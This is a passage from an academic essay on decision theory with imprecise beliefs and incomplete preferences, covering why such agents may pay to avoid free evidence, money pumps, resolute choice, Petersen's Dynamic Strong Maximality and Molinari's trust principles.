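X gives A+ where Y gives A, and their other outcomes are unranked, so the stricter principle requires the agent to prefer X to Y. For the same reason, the agent must prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

Doody considers a compromise that requires taking the bonus box in Hare's case but permits rolling the die, so the agent can still hear the news. But this makes preferences intransitive. Suppose the first box has a bonus of more than a dollar. The agent must prefer it to the second box with a dollar added. The agent also prefers the second box with a dollar added to the second box with a lottery ticket added, if the ticket has only a tiny chance of winning a million dollars. Yet the agent need not prefer the first box to the second box with the ticket, because the ticket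 might win. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody proves that no decision theory for such choices can satisfy a small set of individually plausible constraints.

Judging state by state also doesn't show that learning is permissible for the committee with the urns. Its members agree about what each outcome is worth, so they can rank any two outcomes. If the marble is black and the committee would have declined the bet after learning the urn, then paying 0.1 to avoid learning it and betting gives 2.9 instead of 0, so learning leads to a worse outcome in that state.

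The argument from swaps with poison is stronger than the analogy with ordinary dominance. An agent that accepts the argument from swaps still prefers the bonus box, but the news does the agent no harm if it leaves its original act only when it prefers another.

### Options the agent would pay to lose

An expected utility maximiser never has reason to pay to remove an option, provided that having the option doesn't change anything else, because it can simply decline the option. An agent with preference gaps can't always rely on this.

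Suppose the agent will hear the news whatever it does, but can arrange beforehand to have the plain box withdrawn after the news. That leaves it with the bonus box, which is worth 8 or 14. If both boxes stay available and it picks at random, it expects 7.5 or 13.5. It will therefore pay any price below 0.5 to have the plain box withdrawn.

The agent has to make this arrangement before it hears the news. Suppose it learns that the bonus box holds A. Paying 0.4 to lose the plain box would then leave it with 10.6 on both functions, while picking at random is worth 7.5 on one and 13.5 on the other. Paying is better on one function and worse on the other, so the agent no longer prefers to pay. The same is true if the bonus box holds B.

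Free information and free options have the same downside here because hearing the news also adds options. An agent that chooses without the news has two plans, taking the bonus box and taking the plain one. The news adds two more, taking A wherever it is and taking B wherever it is.

| Plan | Function with B at 4 | Function with B at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bonus box | 8 | 14 |
| Always take the plain box | 7 | 13 |
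| Always take A | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Always take B | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Pick at random after the news | 7.5 | 13.5 |

Each of the new plans is the best of the four on one function and worse than the bonus box on the other. An agent that could commit to one of them might find the news useful. But an agent that picks at random gets the average of all four plans, which is worse than the bonus box on both functions.

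A traveller who books a mystery holiday could be in this position. Suppose she can exchange the holiday once she learns the destination, but loses a small discount if she does. If she knows she would exchange it half the time without preferring the alternative, she has reason to pay slightly more for a holiday she can't exchange.

### When closing a gap is worth something

The agent could think harder about what it wants instead of avoiding news and options. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this kind of reflection. Their agent takes a roughly described act, such as "go skiing", and distinguishes more specific versions of it. They assume that the act's present value to the agent equals the value the agent expects to give it after reflection, and that the versions may turn out to differ in value.

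For an agent with one utility function, free reflection on its best act then has strictly positive expected value. If the two versions are worth u and v, and the rough act would lead to the first with probability q, the rough act is worth q × u + (1 − q) × v. After reflection the agent can choose the better version, and the larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. If each further round of reflection lowers utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected benefit than the last, the agent should continue until the expected benefit falls below that amount.

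London and Mohseni also consider an agent with two values that it can't weigh against each other. Reflection may reveal a version of an act that is better by both values. Their example is an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. The two seem to be in pure conflict until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A single agent with two conflicting values might find a similar solution, and then it wouldn't need to decide how much weight each value deserves. The theorem implies a positive probability of finding such a solution if the agent's expectations allow for one, but doesn't guarantee it.

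In the box problem, suppose the agent discovers that the skiing holiday, A, comes in two versions, one worth 18 on both functions and the other worth 2. Their average is 10, the value the agent gave to A before. If it can choose the version, it now prefers A to B even when B has the bonus. With the news, it can take A from whichever box holds it and expect 18.5 on both functions. Without the news, the bonus box is worth 12 on one function and 18 on the other, so the agent now wants to hear the news.

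But the guarantee for a single utility function doesn't carry over to agents with gaps. Suppose an act is worth 10 on both functions and the only alternative is worth 9 on both. Reflection splits the act into two versions, one worth 14 and 6 on the two functions and the other worth 6 and 14. Neither version is better than the alternative on both functions, so maximality now permits all three options. An agent that picks among them with equal chances expects about 9.67 on both functions, less than the 10 it would have had without reflecting. E-admissibility avoids this loss because it still forbids the alternative, and picking between the two versions with equal chances is worth 10 on both functions.

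Reflection could also close the gap by changing the agent's preferences. Suppose that after hearing the news, the agent will come to value B at either 4 or 16, with equal chances. It will then always take A in the first case and always take B in the second. This prospect is worth 7.5 or 13.5 by its present functions, the same as picking at random, so the agent should still pay 0.4 to avoid the news. Changing the chances doesn't help, because no probability makes the prospect better than the bonus box by both functions.

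The answer is different if the agent thinks that one of the functions already represents its true values and that reflection will reveal which. If it considers them equally likely and can compare their scales, it can average them. The bonus box is then worth 11, while hearing the news and learning its true values is worth ½ × 10.5 + ½ × 16.5 = 13.5. This agent, however, was only uncertain about its values. A and B are worth the same on the averaged function, so even a small bonus to one would have made the agent prefer it, and Good's theorem applied from the start.

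## Is an agent that pays for ignorance exploitable?

An agent that pays 0.1 not to learn which urn the coin selected, and then bets on black, is 0.1 worse off than if it had learned the urn and made the same bet. Critics often call such agents exploitable, but the word covers three different criticisms. The first is that the agent's own preferences force it into a sure loss. The second is that it ends up with a dominated plan, which does worse in every state than another plan available from the start. The third and mildest is that it forgoes a gain it could have had for certain.

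### A sure loss, a dominated plan and a forgone gain

The usual way to force a sure loss on someone is a money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with, but less money. At every step, her preferences require her to trade.

Kay's preference gap leaves her open to a milder problem. Suppose she has the seven-day holiday and can trade it for a later choice between the painting course and the six-day holiday. She doesn't prefer the seven-day holiday to the course, so she may make the trade. She doesn't prefer the course to the six-day holiday either, so she may then choose the six-day holiday. She would lose a day at the beach, though her preferences also allowed her to avoid that loss.

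In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls a money pump forcing if the agent's preferences require it to take the loss, and non-forcing if they only allow it. He proves that in decisions without chance events, no forcing money pump works against an agent that chooses by a version of maximality, even if the agent never looks ahead. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

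In the urn problem, the relevant plans give the following results when ignorance costs 0.1.

| Plan | Marble is black | Marble is white |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the urn, then bet whichever it is | 3 | −1 |
| Pay 0.1 not to learn, then bet | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Learn the urn, then decline whichever it is | 0 | 0 |

The agent that pays has a dominated plan, because learning and then betting gives a better result than paying and then betting, whatever the marble's colour. The agent also forgoes a gain, since saving the fee is the same as receiving 0.1 for listening. Bradley and Steele describe aversion to information as effectively refusing free money. Neither criticism applies if ignorance is free, because refusing the information and then betting gives the same results as learning it and then betting.

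The agent in this case is not forced into a sure loss. It gains 2.9 if the marble is black, and before the draw it expects to gain 0.9. It also isn't caught in a cycle, since it pays once, bets and stops.

Someone could still impose a sure loss on an agent that didn't know what was coming. Suppose an agent that uses Gamma-maximin pays one informant 0.9 for silence, and then another informant turns up with the same threat. The first fee is gone whatever the agent does, so it again compares an expected 0.1 from paying with 0 from listening, and pays. After four informants it has paid 3.6, which is more than the bet can win. If it had foreseen all four, it would have listened to the first and paid nobody. Unexpected costs can also ruin an expected utility maximiser, for instance if toll booths keep appearing on the road to something it wants.

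### Firms that sell silence

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld imagined firms that earn their money by withholding information from people who would rather not have it. In the urn problem, such a firm could charge a Gamma-maximin agent any price below 1 per decision. An agent that follows maximality and knows that it bets on each urn half the time would have to pay any price below 0.5.

Suppose the Gamma-maximin agent faces a hundred of these decisions, each with its own coin toss and pair of urns, and has no idea how the contents of one pair relate to those of another. The agent pays the firm 0.9 each time to avoid listening, for a total of 90. It expects its bets to bring in 100, so it expects to keep 10, whereas it would get 0 by listening each time and then declining to bet. It has about a 31% chance of finishing with a loss, which falls to about 5% over a thousand decisions. An agent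 that listened and bet every time would finish the hundred decisions exactly 90 better off than the one that paid, however the marbles came out.

The agent can lose more at higher prices. Bradley and Steele's extended version of maximality lets an agent pay as much as 1.4 when it has no idea how it will choose. If it does so a hundred times, it expects to lose 40, and the chance of an overall loss is about 97%. The agent's preferences never require it to pay, and it could stop at any time, but the rule gives it very little protection because it permits every one of these payments.

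The firm also needs the agent's decisions to stay separate. Suppose all hundred draws come from the same two urns, with each marble going back after its draw, and the agent can hear every coin toss before it places any bets. If X holds k black marbles, one bet on a draw from X and one on a draw from Y are together worth

(0.4k − 1) + (3 − 0.4k) = 2.

The k cancels, so Gamma-maximin now recommends betting in pairs. A hundred tosses give about 46 pairs on average, worth about 92 in total. The agent would expect 100 if it heard none of the tosses, so it would pay only about 8 to avoid hearing them. If each draw had its own urns, it would pay nearly 100.

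### Is the better plan available?

A sophisticated chooser accused of following a dominated plan can reply that the better plan isn't available to it. It will decline the bet once it learns the urn, so its choice is between 0.9 and 0.

Bradley and Steele compare the agent who pays for ignorance to Odysseus, who wants to hear the sirens' song. He would most like to listen untied and stay on board, but he knows the song would make him jump into the sea and drown, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He has to treat his later self as another player in a game, whose moves he can predict but not control. The agent with the urns likewise pays the fee to keep its later self from making a choice it now wants to avoid.

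We can test this defence by letting the agent commit to the better plan. Suppose a bookmaker lets it place the bet before it learns the urn, and it can't cancel afterwards. A Gamma-maximin agent will then bet in advance and pay nothing to avoid the information. If its only alternative were to learn the urn first, it would pay up to 1 for the right to bet in advance. The agent therefore doesn't dislike the information itself. It pays to avoid it because it has no other way to commit to the bet.

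Agents with precise beliefs can have a dominated plan for the same reason. The prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to reverse his updating will pay not to observe anything. He would do better in every state if he observed for free, ignored what he saw and took the same act. Neth argues that rationality can also require an agent to reject free information when it is merely unsure how it will update. In these cases, the earlier and later selves together waste money, but the earlier self chooses its best option given how it expects the later self to act.

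The sirens drive Odysseus mad, whereas the agent in the urn problem has only learned which urn a coin selected. It has updated as it intended to, and its values and decision rule haven't changed. If the rule is Gamma-maximin, the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves comes from the rule and the credal set together. The defence shows why paying is sensible given this conflict, but it doesn't show that an agent should accept a rule that produces it.

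*The Price of Relearning* (2026) compares three ways of using worst-case reasoning to make a series of choices: committing to a plan, working backwards with a credal set built for that purpose, and letting each later self decide afresh. It gives two conditions for these always to agree: the credal set must be "rectangular", and the beliefs that later selves construct must fit with the earlier ones. Neither condition implies the other.

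A rectangular set contains every function formed by combining its members' probabilities conditional on different observations. In the weather problem, adding one such function made a Gamma-maximin agent decline the mixed bet from the start and stop avoiding the coin. Applying the same remedy to the urns requires adding a function under which neither urn holds any black marbles, although the agent knows that they hold ten between them. The agent would also give up a bet that it now values at 1.

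Under maximality, the sophisticated chooser's defence is weaker. Odysseus needs a rope because he will later want to jump, but an agent that follows maximality has no preference for declining the bet after it learns the urn. If it declines half the time, this is only because of how it picks between options when it prefers neither. It can truthfully say that it doesn't expect to carry out the better plan, but not that the plan would require its later self to act against its preferences.

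### Judging whole plans

Suppose the agent applies its decision rule once, at the start, to complete plans. Each plan specifies whether to pay to avoid the information and what to do after every observation. Maximality then never permits paying, because instead of paying c and taking some act, the agent could learn the information and take the same act whatever it observed. That plan's expected utility is higher by c under every function. The same argument works for E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin.

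With a fee of 0.1, the urn problem has six plans.

| Plan | Mrs. Black | Five black marbles in each urn | Mr. White | Permitted by maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Pay, then decline | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Learn, bet on both urns | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Learn, bet on X only | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Learn, bet on Y only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
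| Learn, decline on both urns | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Three learning plans remain: always betting, betting only if the urn is X, and betting only if it is Y. E-admissibility permits the same three. Gamma-maximin selects always betting, because its lowest value is 1 and no other plan's lowest value is above 0.9. Maximality forbids always declining, because under every function that plan is worth less than always betting. But an agent that applied maximality afresh after learning which urn it was could decline in either case.

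The guarantee that Iskandar proved in July 2026 for Gamma-maximin agents that may choose a policy of ignoring the signal rests on similar reasoning. An act has the same lowest expected value whether the agent does it without the signal or does it whatever the signal shows, so having more policies to choose from can't reduce the best of these lowest values.

He also shows what can happen without this freedom. A signal and an unseen condition each take the value 0 or 1. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the two match and −1 if they differ, while not treating is worth 0. The signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. Without the signal, an agent using Gamma-maximin doesn't treat, which guarantees 0. Now suppose the agent has to treat after one value of the signal and not after the other. It will treat half the time, and in the worst case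 the signal and the condition never match. Either policy therefore has a lowest expected value of ½ × (−1) = −0.5. This is 0.5 less than the agent was guaranteed without the signal, so the value of the information is −0.5.

Iskandar calls his theorem a static counterpart of Bradley and Steele's result, but the cause of the loss is different. In his example, the agent loses options by looking, since it may no longer treat everyone or nobody, so the information isn't free in Good's sense. In the urn problem, every option remains available. The agent can still bet no matter which urn it learns about, but it can't count on doing so if it will apply Gamma-maximin again.

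Iskandar thinks the guarantee applies when analysts use the value of information to set research priorities, because they are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. But the guarantee also requires them to stick to the policy that looked best beforehand. A health agency could do this by publishing its decision rule before a trial reports. If it instead applied Gamma-maximin anew after seeing the results, it could abandon the policy that looked best at the start, as the agent with the urns does.

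### Keeping to a plan without acting against a preference

Whether an agent must act against a strict preference to follow its plan depends on the decision rule. Suppose a plan prescribes act A after observation E, but once the agent has seen E it prefers act B. Under maximality, B must then have higher expected utility than A according to every probability function in the agent's set. Replacing A with B after E would therefore have improved the whole plan according to every function, as long as they all gave E positive probability. So maximality would have ruled out the original plan at the start. An agent that picks a plan permitted by maximality will never have to act against a strict preference to follow it.

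A similar argument works for E-admissibility. If a plan is best under one function before the observation, the acts it prescribes are still best under that function afterwards, so the rule still permits them.

Gamma-maximin differs from maximality because the worst case for one part of a plan need not be the worst case for the whole plan, as in the weather problem. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the lowest value of betting is −1, so the agent prefers to decline, but its best plan requires it to bet. The objections to resolute choice therefore apply in full to Gamma-maximin, whereas an agent that follows maximality can keep to its plan without acting against its current preferences.

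However, the agent does have to remember its plan. Otherwise, after learning that the urn is X, it could decline to bet because betting only after learning Y was a permitted plan. After learning that the urn is Y, it could decline because betting only after learning X was permitted. Each choice belongs to some permitted plan, but an agent disposed to make both will never bet, and never betting is not a permitted plan.

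Petersen proposes a rule for agents that re-examine their plans as they go. It builds on Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, removes every option that the agent likes less than some other option, then removes any option the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed. The second step makes no difference if preferences are transitive, as they are for agents with a set of probability or utility functions.

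Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans and adds a way of breaking ties. If several plans are acceptable now, the agent must avoid any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Suppose Kay has given up the seven-day holiday and is choosing between the course and the six-day holiday. Either is acceptable given her current preferences. The six-day holiday is worse than the seven-day one she could have had, so under the rule she must take the course. She doesn't have to act against a preference, because she never preferred the six-day holiday to the course.

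Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan it likes less than another that was available at the start. The theorems assume precise beliefs and incomplete preferences, so they apply most directly to Hare's two boxes. Paying 0.4 to avoid the news and then taking the bonus box is worse on both utility functions than hearing the news and taking the same box, so the agent will not pay. For agents that simply look ahead and re-plan, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Agents that reason backwards from their later choices don't need to meet this condition.

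Petersen's backward reasoning differs from Bradley and Steele's in how it treats later choices that are still open. Petersen uses a procedure called splitting, from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent divides its problem into one part for each way its later choices could go, solves each part, and adopts the solution it likes best. With the urns, it could consider the four combinations of betting and declining and settle on always betting. Bradley and Steele's agent has to allow for all four combinations because it doesn't control which will occur.

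Splitting is the better method if the agent can decide now how it will later pick between options it doesn't rank. This seems a modest assumption, since its later self has, in Rabinowicz's phrase, no "positive reason for deviation". But an agent can't use splitting this way if its later picks are beyond its control, for instance because someone has built it to choose at random, so paying may still be the best it can do.

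Splitting is not enough to avoid dominated plans. Petersen shows that an agent whose preferences aren't transitive can follow both Splitting and Strong Maximality and still end up with a plan it likes less than another. The extra condition in Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this.

### Acting as if the preferences were complete

An agent that always follows one plan may look as though it has no preference gaps. If Kay reliably gave up a seven-day holiday and then chose the course over a six-day one, an observer might conclude that she preferred the course.

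Petersen uses the term "trammelling concern" for the worry that an agent's choices will gradually fill in its preference gaps. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a version of it in a comment on Petersen's article. On his reading, the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. He objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the gaps disappear at once instead of over time.

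Petersen replies that an agent can pick an option without its preferences requiring that choice. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. If it picks arbitrarily and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay. Similarly, if Kay chooses the course when both holidays are available, she might choose the seven-day holiday the next time she has the same options. Someone who preferred the course to both holidays wouldn't do that.

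The reply is harder to apply when the agent discovers options it hadn't thought of, because its original plan didn't cover them. Petersen proves that, in decisions without chance events, an agent that discovers new choices but no new outcomes remains as free as before to pick among the outcomes its original plans permitted. New outcomes can reduce its freedom. Suppose Kay turns down the seven-day holiday for what she believes is a place on the course, and then finds that she can have the six-day holiday instead. To avoid ending up with something worse than she turned down, she has to take the course, although she still doesn't prefer it to the six-day holiday.

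If preferences are transitive, the agent can still pick freely among available outcomes that it leaves unranked, provided it prefers no other outcome to any of them. Petersen also finds that if the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, it can pick freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

That count assumes that comparability is transitive, which is often false. Poison is worse than both an apple and an orange, so it is comparable with each, but the apple and the orange may not be comparable with each other. If one outcome is worse than all the others, the outcomes can't be divided into separate classes. The result about unranked outcomes doesn't need this assumption, so it applies to many more agents.

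Petersen's reply shows that the agent had a preferential gap when it picked its plan, and that it may pick differently when it faces a similar choice again. Wentworth is concerned with what the agent does while carrying out the plan. Suppose the mule is halfway to the hay when someone tries to lead it to the water. It could follow them, or struggle free and reach the hay slightly bruised. Hay with a bruise is still unranked against water, so maximality permits a plan that includes struggling, and Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't forbid it either. Ensuring that the mule never struggles over where it is led would require another rule.

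## Does aversion to evidence show that imprecise beliefs are irrational?

An agent that chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it never has to pay to avoid free evidence, even if its beliefs are imprecise. But most theories of imprecise belief let the agent choose afresh at each step, and then it may pay. Critics blame the beliefs. Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

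1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. Imprecise beliefs, and the incomplete preferences that go with them, can be rational.
3. Every plausible decision theory for imprecise beliefs sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence.

If imprecise beliefs can be rational, then a rational agent can follow a plausible decision theory and pay to avoid free information. This contradicts the claim that paying to avoid free information is irrational.

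### The case for precise beliefs

One response is to insist on precise beliefs. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational choice may ever require or permit someone to pay not to see free data. If it may not, the only acceptable theory they know of is Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved probability function. Neth reports that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein likewise object that theories of ambiguity aversion excuse an aversion to information "which most economists would consider absurd or irrational".

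The philosopher Adam Elga argues separately for precision. As *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* summarises it, anyone who permits imprecise beliefs must explain how those beliefs should guide action, and no acceptable explanation exists. In Elga's example, your probability for some proposition H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and straight afterwards a bet that wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets wins exactly $5. If H has probability h, the first bet is worth 15 − 25h dollars and the second is worth 25h − 10. Each has a positive value under some probability functions in your set and a negative value under others, so maximality permits you to turn down both and miss a certain $5.

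As with the urns, you can defend each refusal separately but not both together. An agent that remembers turning down the first bet, and won't accept a result worse than one it could have had, must take the second. A critic may reply that an offer you have already declined affects nothing you now care about, so it shouldn't change what you do. But that objection is about how to make a series of choices, and it leaves open whether the beliefs are irrational.

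Critics of imprecise beliefs also need more than Good's theorem gives them, because the theorem protects any agent with a single probability function, however the agent arrived at it. Mrs. Black has no evidence for her certainty that the black marbles are in X, yet she would never pay to avoid learning which urn the coin selected. The committee may pay to avoid learning this, even though its credal set matches what anyone actually knows about the urns. Willingness to look at new evidence is therefore a poor test of whether an agent's beliefs fit the evidence it already has. Bradley and Steele regard giving up imprecise beliefs as a last resort.

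### Looking for a theory that never permits payment

Someone could instead try to show that a plausible theory of imprecise belief never permits paying to avoid free evidence. A quick way is to redefine "free" so that evidence counts as free for an agent only if the agent's decision theory would not have the agent pay to avoid it. By definition, nobody would then pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele reject this move because it makes the principle empty, and because Good's definition already makes sense for many decision theories. Learning which urn the coin selected, for example, is free in Good's sense whatever rule the agent follows.

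A better reply is to apply the decision rule to whole plans, because maximality then forbids every plan that includes paying to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele rule this out by counting only the acts available now as options and treating later choices as facts for the agent to predict. Their claim that every plausible theory permits payment depends on this assumption, which defenders of resolute choice reject.

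In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye accepts that the usual principle fails under nonclassical decision theories and defends a replacement for resolute agents. The replacement also covers choices between more and less informative free evidence, whereas the usual principle covers only the choice between free evidence and none.

### Is it always irrational to pay?

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* attacks the principle itself, arguing that it applies much less widely than most decision theorists believe. Decision theorists already accept that information can hurt a player in a game. In an example from Martin Osborne, two players each get 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one of them learns it, she gets at most 1.5, because the other expects her to use what she knows and plays more cautiously. On the usual view, this can't happen to someone deciding alone,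 since she can always ignore what she learns.

Wheeler's counterexample has the same structure as the weather problem. You must either pay 50 cents or take a €1 bet at even odds. The bet is on Germany to win the next World Cup if a fair coin lands heads, and against Germany if it lands tails. Before you see the coin, the bet has an expected value of 0, so you take it. But your probability that Germany will win ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so after you see the coin, the expected value could be as low as −80 cents. If you follow Gamma-maximin, you will then pay the 50 cents, so you should prefer not to see the coin.

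The example shows that the principle and Gamma-maximin conflict, but not which to give up. Someone who finds the principle obvious will conclude that Gamma-maximin is a bad rule. Grünwald and Halpern give the principle's critics limited support, because their doctor does best by ignoring the patient's address and can do so without penalty.

Bradley and Steele replace the principle with a weaker one, that refusing free evidence should never be the only admissible choice. For an agent with complete preferences, this is nearly as strong as the original. If refusing is not better than looking at the evidence, then looking is at least as good, so looking is better than paying to refuse. An agent with incomplete preferences may leave the two unranked, in which case it may do either. Maximality meets the weaker demand if the agent has no idea how it will pick among admissible options, while Gamma-maximin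 does not.

The original complaint was that the agent wastes its money, but an agent could do so at every opportunity without violating the weaker demand. Maximality sometimes fails to meet even this demand, since it requires an agent that knows it will bet on either urn with probability ½ to pay any price below 0.5. Bradley and Steele reply that no plausible rule does better, and they rely on an older argument about what an agent must give up if it doesn't maximise expected utility.

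### Giving up independence or giving up completeness

Expected utility theory requires both complete preferences and independence. Let Z be an event with a known probability, and let A, B and C be any options. Independence requires you to prefer A to B exactly when you prefer "A if Z happens, otherwise C" to "B if Z happens, otherwise C". The reasoning is that you get C in the same circumstances either way, so C shouldn't affect the comparison.

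Many people violate independence. They prefer $3,000 for certain (A) to an 80% chance of $4,000 (B), but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Let C be getting nothing, and let Z be an event with a probability of 25%. Then "A if Z, otherwise C" is a 25% chance of $3,000, and "B if Z, otherwise C" is a 20% chance of $4,000. So these people prefer A to B, but prefer the mixture containing B to the one containing A.

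Bradley and Steele use a decision tree, adapted from Seidenfeld, to show that a sophisticated chooser with such preferences must pay to avoid information. At the start, the chooser can find out whether Z happened or pay a small fee to choose without knowing.

| | If Z happens | If Z doesn't happen | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out first | Chooses between A and B, and takes A | Gets C | A 25% chance of $3,000 |
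| Pays to choose now | Gets B, which it chose in advance | Gets C | A 20% chance of $4,000, less the fee |

The agent works backwards. If it finds out that Z happened, it will take the certain $3,000, so finding out amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000. If it pays, it can commit itself to B, which amounts to a 20% chance of $4,000. It strictly prefers the latter, so it will pay some fee to commit. Its preferences require this even though its probabilities are precise.

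Gamma-maximin has the same defect. It can rank any two options because it gives each a single value, but it violates independence. In the weather problem, let Z be the coin landing heads, and let A be declining to bet, B the bet on rain and C the bet on dry. The agent prefers declining, worth 0, to the bet on rain, which has a lowest value of −0.15. But "rain if heads, otherwise dry" is the mixed bet, worth 0.10 under every function, while "decline if heads, otherwise dry" has a lowest value of −0.075. If the agent must bet on dry after tails, it will pay any fee below 0.175 to avoid seeing the coin before it chooses.

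Maximality avoids the reversal because it compares options under one function at a time. Under any function P,

EU(A if Z, otherwise C) − EU(B if Z, otherwise C) = P(Z) × [EU(A given Z) − EU(B given Z)].

C no longer affects the comparison. If A is better than B under every function once Z has happened, then the mixture containing A was also better than the mixture containing B under every function beforehand. But preferences may now be incomplete, since the functions may disagree about A and B. Bradley and Steele think this incompleteness is worth accepting. They also cite a theorem of Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, which they take to show that an agent with imprecise beliefs can't both have complete preferences and avoid aversion to information.

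An agent with incomplete preferences can also be obliged to pay to avoid evidence if it knows how it will pick between options it doesn't rank, so the contrast isn't quite the one they draw. The two agents differ in what they must do to follow their original plans instead. The agent that violates independence has to take B when it prefers A, while the agent that follows maximality only has to pick differently between options it doesn't rank.

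### Trusting a better-informed self

Molinari offers a different defence of imprecise agents. He suggests that an agent may value evidence without always being willing to receive it, if the agent treats the beliefs it would have with more evidence as those of an expert. He takes this approach partly because theories of sequential choice face unsettled questions, such as what counts as an available action.

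For precise beliefs, a principle called Reflection expresses this kind of trust. Suppose you learn only that the expert gives rain a probability of 0.7. Your own probability for rain should then be 0.7. More generally,

P(A | the expert gives A probability s) = s.

An agent that is certain to conditionalise satisfies this principle when the expert is its own better-informed self.

The obvious extension to credal sets, which Molinari calls Value Reflection, replaces the number s with the expert's range of probabilities for A. Roger White used his painted coin to show that Value Reflection conflicts with dilation. If your probabilities for Q range from 0.1 to 0.9, you know before the toss that your probabilities for heads will have the same range afterwards, whichever face you see. Supposing something you already know doesn't change your probabilities, so Value Reflection requires your probabilities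 for heads to range from 0.1 to 0.9 now. But you know the coin is fair, so they should all be ½.

White counted this against imprecise beliefs, but Molinari rejects Value Reflection. Value Reflection depends only on the range of probabilities for heads, which is the same whichever face comes up, even though the probability functions that give heads the highest probability after one face give it the lowest after the other.

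His own principles concern gambles. A gamble is desirable to an agent if it has positive expected value under every function in the agent's credal set. Strong Total Trust requires you to find a gamble desirable on the supposition that the expert does. Weak Total Trust requires only that, on the same supposition, you don't find the opposite side of the gamble desirable.

Molinari proves that an agent has Strong Total Trust in its future self, after it conditions prior by prior on the evidence. He assumes that the possible observations are mutually exclusive and that every probability function in the agent's set gives every possibility a positive probability. Suppose a gamble would be desirable after any of several observations. Then every function gives it a positive expected value after each of them. Given only that one of these observations occurs, each function's expected value for the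 gamble is an average of those positive values, so it is positive too.

The theorem is consistent with dilation because it places no constraint on you when the expert has no firm view. For example, suppose a bet on the painted coin gains $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. After you see either face, the bet's expected value could be anything from −$71 to $81. Your later self, who is the expert here, finds neither the bet nor its opposite desirable, so you have no verdict to share.

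Another principle, Identity Reflection, also survives dilation. It requires you to adopt an entire credal set on the supposition that it is the expert's. Molinari objects that it prevents you from deferring to an expert who might be wrong about being the expert. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and each of three scientists gives a different one a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. You want to defer to whichever scientist is most accurate. If the most accurate scientist gives the first hypothesis 0.8, then that hypothesis must be true, so you should give it a probability of 1, but Identity Reflection requires 0.8. Strong Total Trust allows you to defer to the most accurate scientist, as long as your own probabilities are a weighted average of the three scientists'.

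### Does deference excuse the payment?

Critics object that imprecise agents pay to avoid evidence, and a theorem about trust in beliefs doesn't obviously answer that objection. Molinari acknowledges that his sense of valuing evidence is weaker than the one in Good's theorem. He also gives Strong Total Trust an equivalent form that concerns choices, which shows where the two senses differ.

Suppose a black box contains the bet on the painted coin unless your better-informed self prefers declining, in which case it contains declining. Strong Total Trust requires you to prefer such a box to the bet whenever there is some chance that it contains declining. Here there is no such chance, because your later self never finds declining better under every function. The box always contains the bet, so it is worth $5, the same as betting without looking.

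Looking at the coin doesn't give you this box, which defaults to the bet when your later self has no preference. Without the box, your later self might decline the bet. If you treated the bet as your default and abandoned it only for something you preferred, you would have no reason to pay to avoid looking. So the theorem supports a policy for using evidence that an agent with imprecise beliefs is free to adopt or not.

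The theorem also doesn't depend on the agent's decision rule. An agent that follows Gamma-maximin will decline the bet after either face, so it will pay any price below $5 not to look. Yet its credal set is the same, so it satisfies Strong Total Trust as fully as any other agent. It can therefore pay to avoid the evidence even though it treats its better-informed self as an expert about the coin.

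Deference does answer a different objection, that an agent facing dilation must regard its later beliefs as worse than its present ones. The agent would accept any firm judgement its later self reached, so it need not regard those beliefs as worse. It objects to what its later self will do without a firm judgement. The black-box result also covers only choices between two options. With three or more, two credal sets can make exactly the same gambles desirable while E-admissibility permits different choices under each.

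### Precise agents who refuse free evidence

The critics' standard would be unfair if agents with precise beliefs also failed it, and some do. Neth describes Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Each bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she would decline. Suppose she can see the first toss before choosing. She thinks there is some probability ε that she will then commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will come out the other way. If so, she will bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse to look.

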